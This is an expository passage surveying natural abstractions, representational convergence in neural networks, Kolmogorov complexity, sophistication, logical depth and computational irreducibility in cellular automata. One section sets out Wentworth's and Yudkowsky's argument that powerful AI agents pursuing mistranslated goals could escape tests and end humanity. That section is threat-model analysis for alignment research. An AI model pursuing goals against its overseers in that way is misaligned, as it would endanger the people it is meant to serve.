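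Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the results depend on how one divides the system into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share information, because each reveals which side both particles are on. But a physicist might describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, which need not share any information. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. His critics doubted this, since the centre of mass is a reasonable variable. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on some division.

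Another objection was that information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute, much like the encrypted summary that a reader of *What is Abstraction?* described. Wentworth accepted this criticism, and the theorem still guarantees translation only in principle. The critics also worried that there had been no major experiments, although Wentworth considered the hypothesis mostly an empirical claim.

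### Do neural networks converge?

Some of the most relevant experiments compare neural networks. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even when they handle different kinds of data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes images and text, under this hypothesis, as projections of one underlying reality.

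Two networks may use lists of different lengths, so researchers compare how each network arranges the same set of items. For instance, they might give photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. Mutual k-nearest neighbours takes the *k* items that each network places closest to a given item and measures the fraction that the two networks share. If *k* is 10 and they share four, the score is 0.4. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of items and gives a score from 0 to 1.

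*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to. How strong the evidence looks also depends on the measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) compared the usual scores with the scores that networks get by chance when items are paired at random, such as a photograph of a cat with a caption about a bus. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that large models can score highly for reasons unrelated to shared content. After they corrected for this, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in neighbour overlap remained. Larger networks increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

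Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think this correction may have removed too much. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score, and correcting that maximum can erase a trend. They consider it an open question whether networks converge on an overall arrangement. But they point out that overlapping neighbours are a weak criterion and fall well short of the common representation that the original hypothesis claimed.

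*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models, but 0.864 for untrained models with random weights. The similarity between trained models was concentrated in the stages that process the input, and it was greatest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. The high score for untrained models shows that CKA can reflect shared architecture rather than anything learned about the world. It is weaker evidence against convergence, because Gröger and colleagues found the trend unreliable on measures such as CKA, and neighbour overlap might give a different result.

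These results fit the natural abstraction hypothesis but are a weak test of it. The networks mostly learned from text and pictures that people made, so they may agree partly because people had already chosen what to write about and photograph. The measures also don't test for mediation or redundancy, and they don't identify individual concepts, which is what reverse-engineering a network tries to do.

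### Translating without shared concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth sets out what he thinks would follow if the hypothesis failed badly. He attributes much of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, to this one question. His argument, which he calls oversimplified, runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI agents that pursue goals and are far more powerful than humans.
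2. Human concepts have no faithful translation into the concepts these agents use, or the translation is too long to fit inside them.
3. People therefore can't give the agents human values, or instructions that keep their intended meaning.
4. An agent that pursues a mistranslated goal hard enough will eventually reach a case where the translation breaks down, and humanity will not survive it.

In such a world, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable, but he puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about the hypothesis at only 10–20%. He also thinks a translation is more likely to be very long than impossible, so people would need great precision to get it into the system.

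The absence of natural latents would not by itself establish the second premise. Natural latents are necessary for a translation guaranteed to work with every possible Bob. Without them, people might still find a translation that works for one particular AI, but they would have to study that system to find it, and might have to start again with the next one.

People also disagree about whether an imperfect translation would be good enough. In an earlier discussion, a critic suggested to Wentworth that having AI act slowly and reversibly would let people catch perhaps 95% of the problems, and that they could then use that AI to help improve the translation. Wentworth thought most of the danger lay in the remaining cases. A mistranslation can give the expected results nearly every time but fail badly in rare situations that tests seldom produce, so testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

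Yudkowsky's reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* was less sweeping than the position Wentworth had ascribed to him. He would not be surprised to find a recognisable concept of an electron inside an AI. He expected much larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand" and human values. Another commenter objected that an AI that has to predict people would need a good model of what they value, whatever its own concepts were like. Researchers could then look for that model inside the system, though the commenter did not expect the AI to adopt those values. Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether current training methods could reliably point an AI at an intended goal. He doubted that they could, even if the AI already had a concept that matched the goal.

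## Incompressible strings, randomness and organised complexity

Two reasoners can share a short description of something only if one exists. A short proof shows that most strings of digits have no exact description much shorter than themselves, in any programming language. But these strings look like noise, which people rarely want to describe exactly. Living cells and other organised systems are hard to describe for different reasons, and researchers have proposed several measures to distinguish such systems from noise.

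### The shortest program

Computer scientists treat any object as a string of bits, *x*. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity because a short program can print the pair in a loop. The conditional complexity *K*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* given *y* as input. If *x* is the text of a novel, *K*(*x*) might be about a million bits, but if *y* is yesterday's draft and the author has since changed two sentences, *K*(*x* | *y*) is only a few hundred bits.

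The choice of programming language changes *K* by at most a constant. Suppose the shortest Python program for *x* has *k* bits. Attaching it to a Python interpreter written in C gives a C program that outputs *x* and has about *k* + *c* bits, where *c* is the length of the interpreter. A C interpreter written in Python gives the same kind of limit in the other direction. The two complexities therefore differ by at most about the length of the longer interpreter, whatever *x* is.

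This constant is negligible for long strings but not for short ones. An interpreter of 100,000 bits hardly matters for a gigabyte of data, but it far exceeds the complexity of a telephone number. One can make a particular string look simple by inventing a language with a one-letter command for printing it. But as with Dennett's named frames, no language can make more than a small share of strings look simple.

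### Why most strings are incompressible

A description is itself a string of bits, and there are not many short strings. The number of strings with at most *k* bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^*k* = 2^(*k*+1) − 1.

Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of *n* bits have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Such a description has at most *n* − 11 bits, so there are only 2^(*n*−10) − 1 candidates, and each describes at most one string. Since there are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, the share with such a description is less than 2^(*n*−10) / 2^*n*, or 1/1,024. For descriptions more than 20 bits shorter, the share is less than one in a million. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses the same count in deriving limits on short explanations of AI systems.

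The argument covers every lossless method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Programs such as gzip are still useful because the files people keep are very unusual strings, full of repeated words and patches of uniform colour. A file of coin tosses is a more typical string, and the odds are more than 1,000 to 1 that a million tosses of a fair coin will produce one whose complexity is at least 999,990 bits.

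### Nobody can compute *K*

No program can compute *K*(*x*) for every *x*. If one could, a larger program could use it to go through all strings in order of length, compute the complexity of each, and output the first whose complexity is more than a million bits. The counting argument guarantees that such a string exists. But the larger program might be only 50,000 bits long, and it would output a string that, by the definition of *K*, no program of under a million bits can output.

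If the program is longer than a million bits, the programmer can replace "a million" with a larger number *L*. Writing *L* takes only about log₂ *L* bits, so the program's length grows far more slowly than *L*. For a large enough *L*, the program is shorter than *L* bits and the contradiction returns. The argument resembles an old puzzle about "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words", a phrase that seems to define the number in ten words.

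The obvious way to find *K*(*x*) is to try every program from the shortest upwards until one outputs *x*. In a podcast episode on the origins of complexity, the physicist Sean Carroll explains that this method fails because some programs never stop, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running will eventually stop (the halting problem). A searcher could run all the programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and record the length of the shortest one that has output *x* so far. That length will eventually fall to *K*(*x*), but in general the searcher won't know when it has.

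Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of this branch of mathematics, showed that proofs meet a similar obstacle. Take a formal theory, which is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check, and assume that it proves only true statements. Then write a program that does the following:

1. It lists the theory's proofs one after another.
2. It stops at the first proof that "*K*(*x*) is greater than *L*" for some particular string *x*.
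3. It outputs that *x*.

The program's length is about *c* + log₂ *L*, where *c* covers the axioms, the rules and the machinery for listing proofs. If *L* is greater than this length and the program finds a proof, the program is shorter than *L* bits yet outputs *x*, so the theory has proved something false. A theory that proves only true statements therefore cannot contain such a proof for any string when *L* is this large.

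For example, suppose that *c* is 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) for some theory. A one-megabyte file of coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a megabyte, but the theory cannot prove that the file's complexity is much above 12.5 kilobytes. A mathematician could add the missing fact as a new axiom, but the axiom would have to spell out the whole file, making the theory as long as the file.

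Finding one short program that produces a string proves that the string is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't prove the opposite, however long the search. For example, the output of a good encryption program passes every randomness test its designers know of, yet the program and its key together are a short description of it. We have better evidence of incompressibility when we know that a string came from tossing a fair coin, because every string of that length was equally likely and the counting argument shows that few of them can be compressed much. That argument doesn't apply to a brain, a market or a trained neural network, since none of these was drawn at random from all possible strings. Failure to find a short description of one is therefore mainly evidence about the methods people have tried.

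### Coin tosses, pi and a living cell

A record of a million coin tosses is about as complex as a million-bit string can be. Yet most readers can learn everything they want to know about it from the phrase "a million tosses of a fair coin". From that description they can predict 500,000 heads, give or take about 500, and a longest run of heads of about 19. The description leaves out only the result of each toss.

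The digits of pi are the opposite case. A general-purpose compression program can reduce a million decimal digits to about 415 kilobytes by storing each one in about 3.3 bits instead of the 8 that a text file uses. It won't find any further pattern, but a program of less than a kilobyte can calculate all the digits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Someone who received only the second half-million digits, without knowing their source, would probably take them for noise.

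A living cell has a great deal of both organisation and noise. The genome of the bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, or 9.2 million bits at two bits a letter. The cell also contains roughly 20 billion water molecules. Recording their positions and velocities in the same format as for the litre of air takes about 4 trillion bits, some 400,000 times as many as the genome. The Kolmogorov complexity of the cell's full physical state therefore mostly measures the positions and velocities of its water molecules.

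If the cell dies and dissolves into a uniform soup, this number will hardly fall and may well rise. *Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry* (Alamino, 2015) describes this as a long-standing complaint about measures that equate complexity with randomness, since it seems sensible to call an organism more complex alive than decayed. Like the litre of air, the soup has a large *K* but a short useful description, a list of concentrations.

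### Two-part codes

One way to separate organisation from noise is to describe an object in two parts. The first part specifies a set *S* of strings that share the object's regularities, and the second part says which member of the set the object is. The total length is about

*K*(*S*) + log₂ |*S*|,

where *K*(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of *S* and then stops, and |*S*| is the number of members. Dennett's description of his frame of dots, which gives the bars and then the exceptions, has this form.

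| Object | The set *S* | Bits to specify *S* | Bits to pick out the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | That string alone | Few | 0 |
| The first million binary digits of pi | That string alone | Few | 0 |
| A million coin tosses | All million-bit strings | Few | 1,000,000 |
| Dennett's frame with 1% of dots wrong | Frames that differ from perfect bars in nine dots | Few | About 70 |

All four objects need few bits in the third column, although their total lengths differ enormously. A cell would need far more, because a set that contains only working cells takes a long description. Sophistication and effective complexity both measure only the length of the set's description.

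Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel defined in the 1980s, uses compression to separate regularities from noise, so no observer has to specify beforehand which is which. It is the smallest *K*(*S*) among two-part codes whose total length is within a small allowance *c* of *K*(*x*). *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes the aim of such codes as putting all the regularities into the model and all the arbitrary, noisy parts into its input.

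Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, think that sophistication distinguishes interesting from random information more cleanly than any other measure. They also explain why it is of little use for physical systems. When a short program makes random choices, as in a simulation with a simple starting state and simple laws, its output will almost always be typical of what the program produces, so *S* can be the set of all outputs that are about equally likely. Specifying this set takes few bits, so the sophistication is low even if the output looks intricate. By the same reasoning, a universe that developed from a simple beginning through short laws and chance would have low sophistication, even if it contained cells and cities.

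Some strings have a sophistication close to their own length, but mathematicians know how to produce them only by a contrived argument. The measure is also unstable, because a slightly larger allowance *c* can reduce it from nearly the length of the string to almost zero. A variant called coarse sophistication fixes this by adding *c* to the score and choosing the *c* that gives the smallest sum. Neither version is computable, and both are harder to approximate than *K*, because one must find a good set and a good way of picking the string out of it at the same time.

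Effective complexity is a version of the idea by the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd. *Measuring complexity* (2019) explains that they measured the Kolmogorov complexity of the ensemble of all strings with the same regularities, rather than of the string itself. They acknowledged that the observer decides what counts as a regularity, so a biologist can count a cell's genome, membranes and proteins as regularities and treat the motion of its water molecules as noise.

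Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, defined effective complexity precisely. They proved that it is low for incompressible strings and close to the string's length for some others. The measure therefore gives the coin tosses the low score that intuition calls for, without giving every string a low score.

### Short descriptions that take a long time to use

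Charles Bennett proposed measuring computation time instead of program length. The logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it, counting only programs of the minimum length or slightly longer. A row of zeros is shallow because a loop prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the whole record and just prints it. A deep string has a short program that takes a very long time to produce it.

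For example, a simple rule could generate a million chess positions, and a list could record who would win each one with perfect play. A short program could produce the list by following the rules of chess and searching every line of play to its end, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to run. The list is deep unless there is a much faster program of about the same length.

Bennett reasoned that the shortest program for an object is the most plausible account of how it arose, so the program's running time measures the work that went into the object. But Aaronson and colleagues point out that much complicated-looking structure can be made quickly. The Game of Life produces elaborate patterns from a few rules in very little time, and these patterns don't have to be deep. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* also lists several drawbacks of the measure, and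 *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) gives the difficulty of approximating it as its main limitation.

Depth and organisation are related. Ay and colleagues proved that a string must have an astronomically large depth if its effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold. Below that threshold, its depth can be arbitrarily small. According to Aaronson and colleagues, Antunes and Fortnow proved that coarse sophistication nearly equals a version of depth that measures running time on an extremely compressed scale. The difference between them grows at most logarithmically with the string's length.

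### Cream in coffee

In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson credits Carroll with asking why the complexity of physical systems seems to rise and then fall, while their entropy only rises. Cream poured gently on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is the final uniform mixture, but the swirls and tendrils that may form in between would take many words to describe exactly.

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette tried to measure this with a simulation. They started with a square grid whose top half contained cream particles and whose bottom half contained coffee particles. At each step, the program picked two neighbouring particles of different kinds and swapped them. They estimated two quantities as the cream spread:

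- **Entropy:** the size of the full grid after compression with gzip.
- **Apparent complexity:** the compressed size of a blurred version of the grid. The program replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it, and sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream.

Blurring removes the random detail, so a fully mixed cup becomes nearly uniform and compresses well. The entropy estimate rose throughout the simulation, while the apparent complexity rose and then fell, as the researchers had predicted.

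They also ran a control in which cream particles could pass through one another. It showed the same rise and fall, although they could prove that its apparent complexity was always small. When particles move independently, the expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time that has passed. The average over a large enough square stays close to its expected value, so anyone who knows the size of the grid, *n*, and the number of steps, *t*, can calculate the blurred picture. Its complexity is at most about log₂ *n* + log₂ *t* bits plus a constant. For a grid 100 cells wide and a million steps, the logarithms add up to about 27 bits.

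The researchers traced the false peak in the control to sorting cells into shades. Where the average was close to the boundary between two shades, tiny fluctuations pushed neighbouring cells to either side of it, creating a ragged border that took many bits to store. They switched to seven shades, and if a cell was only one shade away from the most common shade in its row, they changed it to that shade. This removed the peak from the control but left a smaller one in the main simulation, which they took as evidence that interacting particles produce real structure.

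That evidence didn't hold up. A few days after they posted the paper, Brent Werness, a probability theorist at the University of Washington, found a serious error. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson explained that a 2009 theorem by Liggett rules out a large apparent complexity in the main simulation too. The remaining peak was probably a border effect that the correction had failed to remove. A ragged horizontal border would grow in proportion to the width of the grid, as the paper had reported for the height of the peak.

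Aaronson maintained that the error affected only the choice of example, not the general idea or the way of measuring it. About ten years later, Carroll said that the revised paper was still to come, and that cream that diffuses without being stirred may never look complex. He suggested photographing a real cup before, during and after mixing, and expected the half-mixed picture to make the largest file. This is plausible for a stirred cup, but the simulation doesn't demonstrate it. Aaronson proposed another model, in which the tip of a cream tendril wanders at random and leaves a trail, and hoped to prove that its apparent complexity becomes large.

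Alamino's simulations of the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins, provide better evidence that a complexity measure can be low for both order and randomness. A measure by Peter Grassberger, which averages the entropy of patterns over blocks of different sizes, is zero both when the spins are all aligned and when they are completely random. It is highest at the critical temperature, where patches of every size occur. The simulations show how complexity varies with temperature, but not how it changes over time in a closed system.

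### Which measure matters to a human reader?

Effective complexity comes closest of these measures to what people mean when they say a system resists simplification. It is the length of the system's description once the detail a reader doesn't want is left out. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't fit that meaning, because it scores a box of gas higher than any more ordered machine of the same size.

To fit a human reader, effective complexity should measure description length relative to what that reader already knows. For example, a position from a real chess game has a much shorter description for a master than for a beginner. The interpreter constant, which theorists can ignore for long strings, corresponds here to the master's years of practice.

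The other change is to add a time limit, like the one in Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity, which doesn't account for what a particular reader knows. Logical depth identifies descriptions that take too long to use but doesn't measure how much there is to learn. Aaronson and colleagues suggest limiting the running time of the programs used to define sophistication, which would also stop "a typical output of these laws" from counting as an adequate model of everything.

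All of this requires someone to decide what counts as noise. Aaronson and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure, asking whether a blur that matches human eyesight would reveal anything about the coffee or only about human eyesight. They reply that physics suggests natural choices. Particles affect their neighbours, so averaging over nearby cells makes more sense than averaging over scattered ones, and instruments detect large features more easily than small ones. These are good reasons to average over nearby cells, but they don't determine how much to blur. Alamino remarks that researchers usually choose the scale somewhat ad hoc.

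Measures that avoid blurring still require choices. Alamino's measure counts the occupied cells on the edges of squares of every size, centred on every point of a grid, and calculates how varied the counts are. He acknowledges that using squares builds in a particular kind of symmetry, and that the right shape depends on the problem. Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger measure how many bits of information a point's past gives about its future. Aaronson and colleagues object that a fully mixed cup would get a high score if it changed slowly enough, because its random details would stay almost the same from one moment to the next. Sophistication needs no decision about noise, but it gives physical systems a useful score only after somebody has chosen a time limit.

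This dependence on a choice would undermine the claim that a system has one true amount of complexity. It is a much smaller problem for a claim about a stated class of questions, because the questions determine which details are noise. Maps of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, show warm and cool spots that differ by about one part in 100,000. Carroll describes the spots as one outcome of a random process whose statistics cosmologists can specify very precisely. A cosmologist testing a theory of that process can ignore where each spot lies, but one who wants to know where galaxies formed needs the positions, because gravity drew matter into the regions that started out slightly denser.

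## Computational irreducibility

A system can have a short, exact description that does little to help anyone predict it, because working out a prediction takes as long as running the system. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has argued since the 1980s that many systems are like this, including some with extremely simple rules. His main examples are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and the states of nearby cells. The Game of Life, in which Dennett described a chess computer being built, is a two-dimensional cellular automaton.

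### Running rule 30 by hand

The elementary cellular automata have a single row of cells, each of which is either 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule must give the new state of the middle cell for each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight new states as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110:

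| Left, middle, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the row starts with a single 1 among 0s. That cell is in the middle of 010, so it stays 1. The 0 on its left is in the middle of 001 and the 0 on its right is in the middle of 100, so both become 1. The row now contains 111. At the next step, the middle 1 becomes 0.

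| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000100000 |
| 1 | 00001110000 |
| 2 | 00011001000 |
| 3 | 00110111100 |
| 4 | 01100100010 |
| 5 | 11011110111 |

The middle column reads 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and continues to look random. Row *n* is 2*n* + 1 cells wide, so computing every row up to row 1,000,000 takes about a trillion cell updates. Wolfram claims that for many rules, including this one, no method reaches row *n* substantially faster than running the rule. He calls such processes computationally irreducible. He proposed the idea in the mid-1980s and developed it at length in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*.

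Some rules do have a shortcut. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives the example of rule 102, under which a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right neighbour and 0 if it doesn't. This amounts to adding the two cells and keeping only whether the sum is odd or even. After two steps, the sum contains the original cell, its neighbour twice, and the next cell along. The two copies of the neighbour cancel, so only two starting cells matter. Repeating the argument shows that after 2^*n* steps a cell depends only on its own starting state and that of the cell 2^*n* places to the right. Finding one cell's state after 1,024 steps therefore takes one comparison of two starting cells instead of 524,800 updates.

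Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their behaviour. Class 1 automata settle into a uniform state, class 2 produce repeating or nested patterns, class 3 look random, and class 4 have small structures that move about and interact. After many computer experiments, he hypothesised that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. But how a rule's output looks is weak evidence of whether the rule is irreducible. Under rule 90, for example, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) uses this rule as an example of class 3, yet it has the same kind of shortcut as rule 102.

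Irreducibility is different from incompressibility. Row 1,000,000 of rule 30 has about two million cells, but a short program containing the rule, the starting cell and the number 1,000,000 describes it exactly, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. A record of coin tosses, by contrast, is almost certainly incompressible but quick to print.

Irreducibility also differs from logical depth, which measures the time needed to produce one particular string. The middle cell of row one billion is either 0 or 1, and a program that prints the right digit finishes at once. The claim about rule 30 is that no single program can take such shortcuts for every *n*.

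### What counts as a shortcut?

People often define an irreducible process as one whose *n*th state nobody can find without going through all the earlier states. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) explains why this definition is too strict. A program could run rule 30 with every 0 and 1 swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would never produce the real earlier rows, but it would do the same work.

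Defining irreducibility by the number of steps has the opposite problem, because nearly any computation can be done in fewer steps. A programmer could prepare a table of 64 entries that gives, for every pattern of six neighbouring cells, the states of the middle two cells two steps later. Each look-up then replaces four ordinary updates. A table that gives the states of ten cells ten steps later would replace a hundred updates per look-up but need about a billion entries. The linear speed-up theorem extends this result to Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. If a machine takes *f*(*n*) steps on an input of length *n*, another can do the same computation in ε*f*(*n*) + *n* steps, however small the fraction ε. A workable definition therefore has to ignore constant factors and compare how fast running times grow with *n*.

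Even the growth rate depends on the machine. Checking whether a text of length *n* reads the same backwards takes on the order of *n*² steps on a Turing machine with one tape, but only *n* with two. The way a problem is represented may matter too. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who started with a game whose rules were reducible and built an equivalent version that appeared irreducible. They noted that it would be more conclusive to take one of Wolfram's irreducible automata and find an equivalent version with a shortcut.

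Zwirn and Delahaye's definition allows for changes of form and ignores constant factors. It has three parts:

1. An enumerating machine computes row *n* for any given *n*, and on the way it writes out all the earlier rows in order. It is efficient if no other enumerating machine is faster by more than a constant factor.
2. A machine approximates an enumerating machine if, on its way to row *n*, it writes out data from which one fixed program can quickly recover each earlier row, in order. "Quickly" means in much less time than an efficient enumerating machine takes per row on average.
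3. An automaton is irreducible if every machine that computes row *n* for every *n* approximates an enumerating machine.

So if an automaton is irreducible, any general method for finding row *n* will produce all the earlier rows along the way, or at least something easy to convert into them. The swapped version of rule 30 no longer counts as a shortcut.

Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no general method for an irreducible automaton can be faster than an efficient enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. By definition, any machine that computes every row of an irreducible automaton leaves data from which the fixed program can recover the earlier rows. Running that program each time new data appear turns the machine into an enumerating machine, and the extra work is too small to change how its running time grows. Since this enumerating machine can't be faster than an efficient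 one by more than a constant factor, neither can the original machine.

In his 2013 paper, Zwirn relaxed the time limit for recovering a row, allowing it to be proportional to the average time per row. These automata could not meet a stricter limit, because just writing out row *n* takes time proportional to *n*. He also added a weaker kind of irreducibility, which must hold only for infinitely many values of *n*. Under the stronger kind, inserting a 1 after every value would make an irreducible function reducible, because half of the values would then be easy to find.

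Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether anything meets the definition of irreducibility, but they listed some candidates, including rule 30, rule 110, the *n*th prime number and the decimal digits of 2ⁿ. The last looks like a poor candidate, because squaring 2⁵⁰⁰ gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ without computing any of the 499 powers in between. Zwirn later made the same point about powers of 3.

### What is proved about rule 110

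Mathematicians have proved more about rule 110 than about any other elementary rule. Under rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Cook had earlier proved that the rule is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The program and its data go in the middle of the starting row, with a repeating pattern on each side. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that the automaton can imitate a Turing machine in a polynomial number of steps, where researchers had at first thought it would need exponentially many.

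Universality limits how large a shortcut can be. Some computations provably need a certain amount of time, and a large enough shortcut for a universal machine would complete them in less. But rule 110 takes more steps than the machine it simulates, so this argument still allows some shortcuts. If rule 110 took *t*³ steps to simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine, for instance, the argument would not rule out predicting the outcome in about *t* steps.

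Neary and Woods also proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time polynomial in the input's length. NC is the class that many processors working in parallel can solve far faster, in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be converted into it. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* shows how such a proof can work. It builds logic circuits into the starting states of two automata in which neighbouring cells vote, so predicting either automaton means working out the circuit's output.

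If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too, which most researchers doubt. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that we therefore can't expect to predict rule 110 very quickly, even with a large amount of parallel hardware. But this result depends on an unproved belief, and it rules out only enormous savings. A parallel method that reached row *n* in time proportional to √*n* would be a very useful shortcut and would not contradict it.

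P-completeness doesn't imply irreducibility. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes an automaton designed to simulate a Turing machine slowly, taking *n*^*k* steps to carry out *n* of the machine's steps, where *k* can be any whole number. Predicting the automaton is still P-complete. With *k* = 3, the automaton needs a million steps to simulate a hundred of the machine's, so for starting rows that encode the machine, anyone who knows the design can run the machine directly instead.

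Some papers overlook these gaps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes from the universality of rule 110 that computing a cell requires simulating each step "without shortcuts". Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, also treat universality as sufficient for irreducibility. Universality isn't sufficient under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, and they list the irreducibility of rule 110 as unproved.

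Even less is known about rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for proofs about its middle column. One question was whether the column ever becomes periodic, and at the time nobody could prove that it doesn't.

Wolfram's more general argument for irreducibility rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. As Tabatabaei Ghomi reports it, the principle includes the conjecture that any process which doesn't settle into a constant or oscillating pattern is a universal computer. If so, a scientist's methods of calculation are no more powerful than the process they are meant to predict, and can't systematically compute its outcome faster than the process itself does. Rule 90 is difficult to reconcile with this version of the conjecture. It need not settle into either kind of pattern, but its shortcut is so large that it would speed up every computation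 if the rule were efficiently universal.

### Coarse-graining rule 128

Someone who can't find a shortcut for predicting every cell may still find one for predicting a summary of the cells. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched all 256 elementary rules for summaries that pass the update-and-summarise test exactly. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells, replaced each block with one summary value, and checked whether these values follow their own automaton. Each step of the summary automaton covers *N* steps of the original.

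Their simplest example is rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. The procedure for blocks of two cells is as follows.

First, work out what happens to a block over two steps. Call the cells in three neighbouring blocks *ab*, *cd* and *ef*. After two steps, *c* is 1 only if all five cells from *a* to *e* started as 1, and *d* is 1 only if all five from *b* to *f* did. This covers all 64 combinations:

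| Starting blocks | Middle block after two steps |
|---|---|
| 11, 11, 11 | 11 |
| 01, 11, 11 | 01 |
| 11, 11, 10 | 10 |
| Any other combination | 00 |

Each block can then be summarized as 1 if it is 11, and as 0 otherwise. The table shows that the middle block will be 11 only if all three blocks are 11 now. The new summary value is therefore 1 only if all three old ones are 1, which is rule 128 again. Updating the summary doesn't require the individual cells, and simulating it takes half as many cells and half as many steps.

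Some summaries fail the test, such as counting a block as 1 if it contains at least one 1. The blocks 01, 11, 11 and the blocks 10, 11, 11 then have the same summary, 1, 1, 1. But after two steps the middle block is 01 in the first case, which counts as 1, and 00 in the second, which counts as 0.

### How many rules can be coarse-grained?

Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including some from all four of Wolfram's classes. For blocks of two, three and four cells, they tried every summary with two values except those that give every block the same value, which left 65,534 summaries for blocks of four. Blocks of two were enough for about a third of the rules. For larger blocks, they merged two of the possible block patterns and then any others that this made necessary. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants obtained by reversing left and right,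 swapping 0 and 1, or both. They suspected that more computing power would have reduced this number.

They were surprised to succeed so often, because a valid summary has to satisfy far more conditions than there are choices in designing it. Among four-state automata they generated at random, only about one in 16 million had a valid summary with two values. Their explanation is that a short program can generate the rule table for large blocks from the eight entries of the original rule, so the table isn't random even when it is huge. In their experiments, automata with more compressible tables were more likely to have a valid summary. They concluded from numerical evidence, without a proof, that almost every automaton has one at a large enough scale.

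Many of these summaries are of little use. The clearest example is for rule 110, which is universal. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it. If a block of five cells counts as 1 when it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise, every block counts as 0 from the first step onwards. This summary passes the test and is perfectly predictable, but it contains no information about what rule 110 is computing.

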